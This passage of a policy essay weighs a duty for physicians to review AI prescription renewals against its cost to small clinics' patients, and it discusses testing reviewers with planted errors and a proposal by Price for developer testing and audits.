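The main objection is that such a duty would reduce patients' access to care. At 20 renewals an hour, reviewing 10,000 renewals a month takes 500 hours, the work of more than three full-time physicians. Proving that review works would also be slow, especially for small clinics. If a clinic handles 500 renewals a month, limits test cases to 2% of the queue, and plants errors in a quarter of them, it would need more than three years to collect results on 100 errors. Clinics with the same software could pool their results, but a clinic where nobody checks might go unnoticed in an average across 20.

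The clinics least able to meet the standard often serve the patients with the fewest alternatives. According to The Regulatory Review, Price points out that smaller and poorer hospitals already rely on their clinicians because they lack the staff to test AI themselves. If such a hospital must go without AI because it can't afford review, some patients will wait months for a doctor or go untreated. An unreviewed AI with a low error rate could be better for them.

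But this is a reason not to require review everywhere, and it doesn't justify accepting review that doesn't work. Paying a physician to sign every renewal unread protects nobody. Price wants developers to test AI with minimal clinician oversight before sale, and experts to audit random samples afterwards. A law could combine his approach with the duty above by letting developers and hospitals prove either that the reviewers catch errors or that the system is safe enough without them. A rural clinic could then use a system proven safe enough without reviewers, and wouldn't have to hire any. Somebody would first have to pay for a study large enough to detect rare harms, and the developer is much better able to do that than the clinic.
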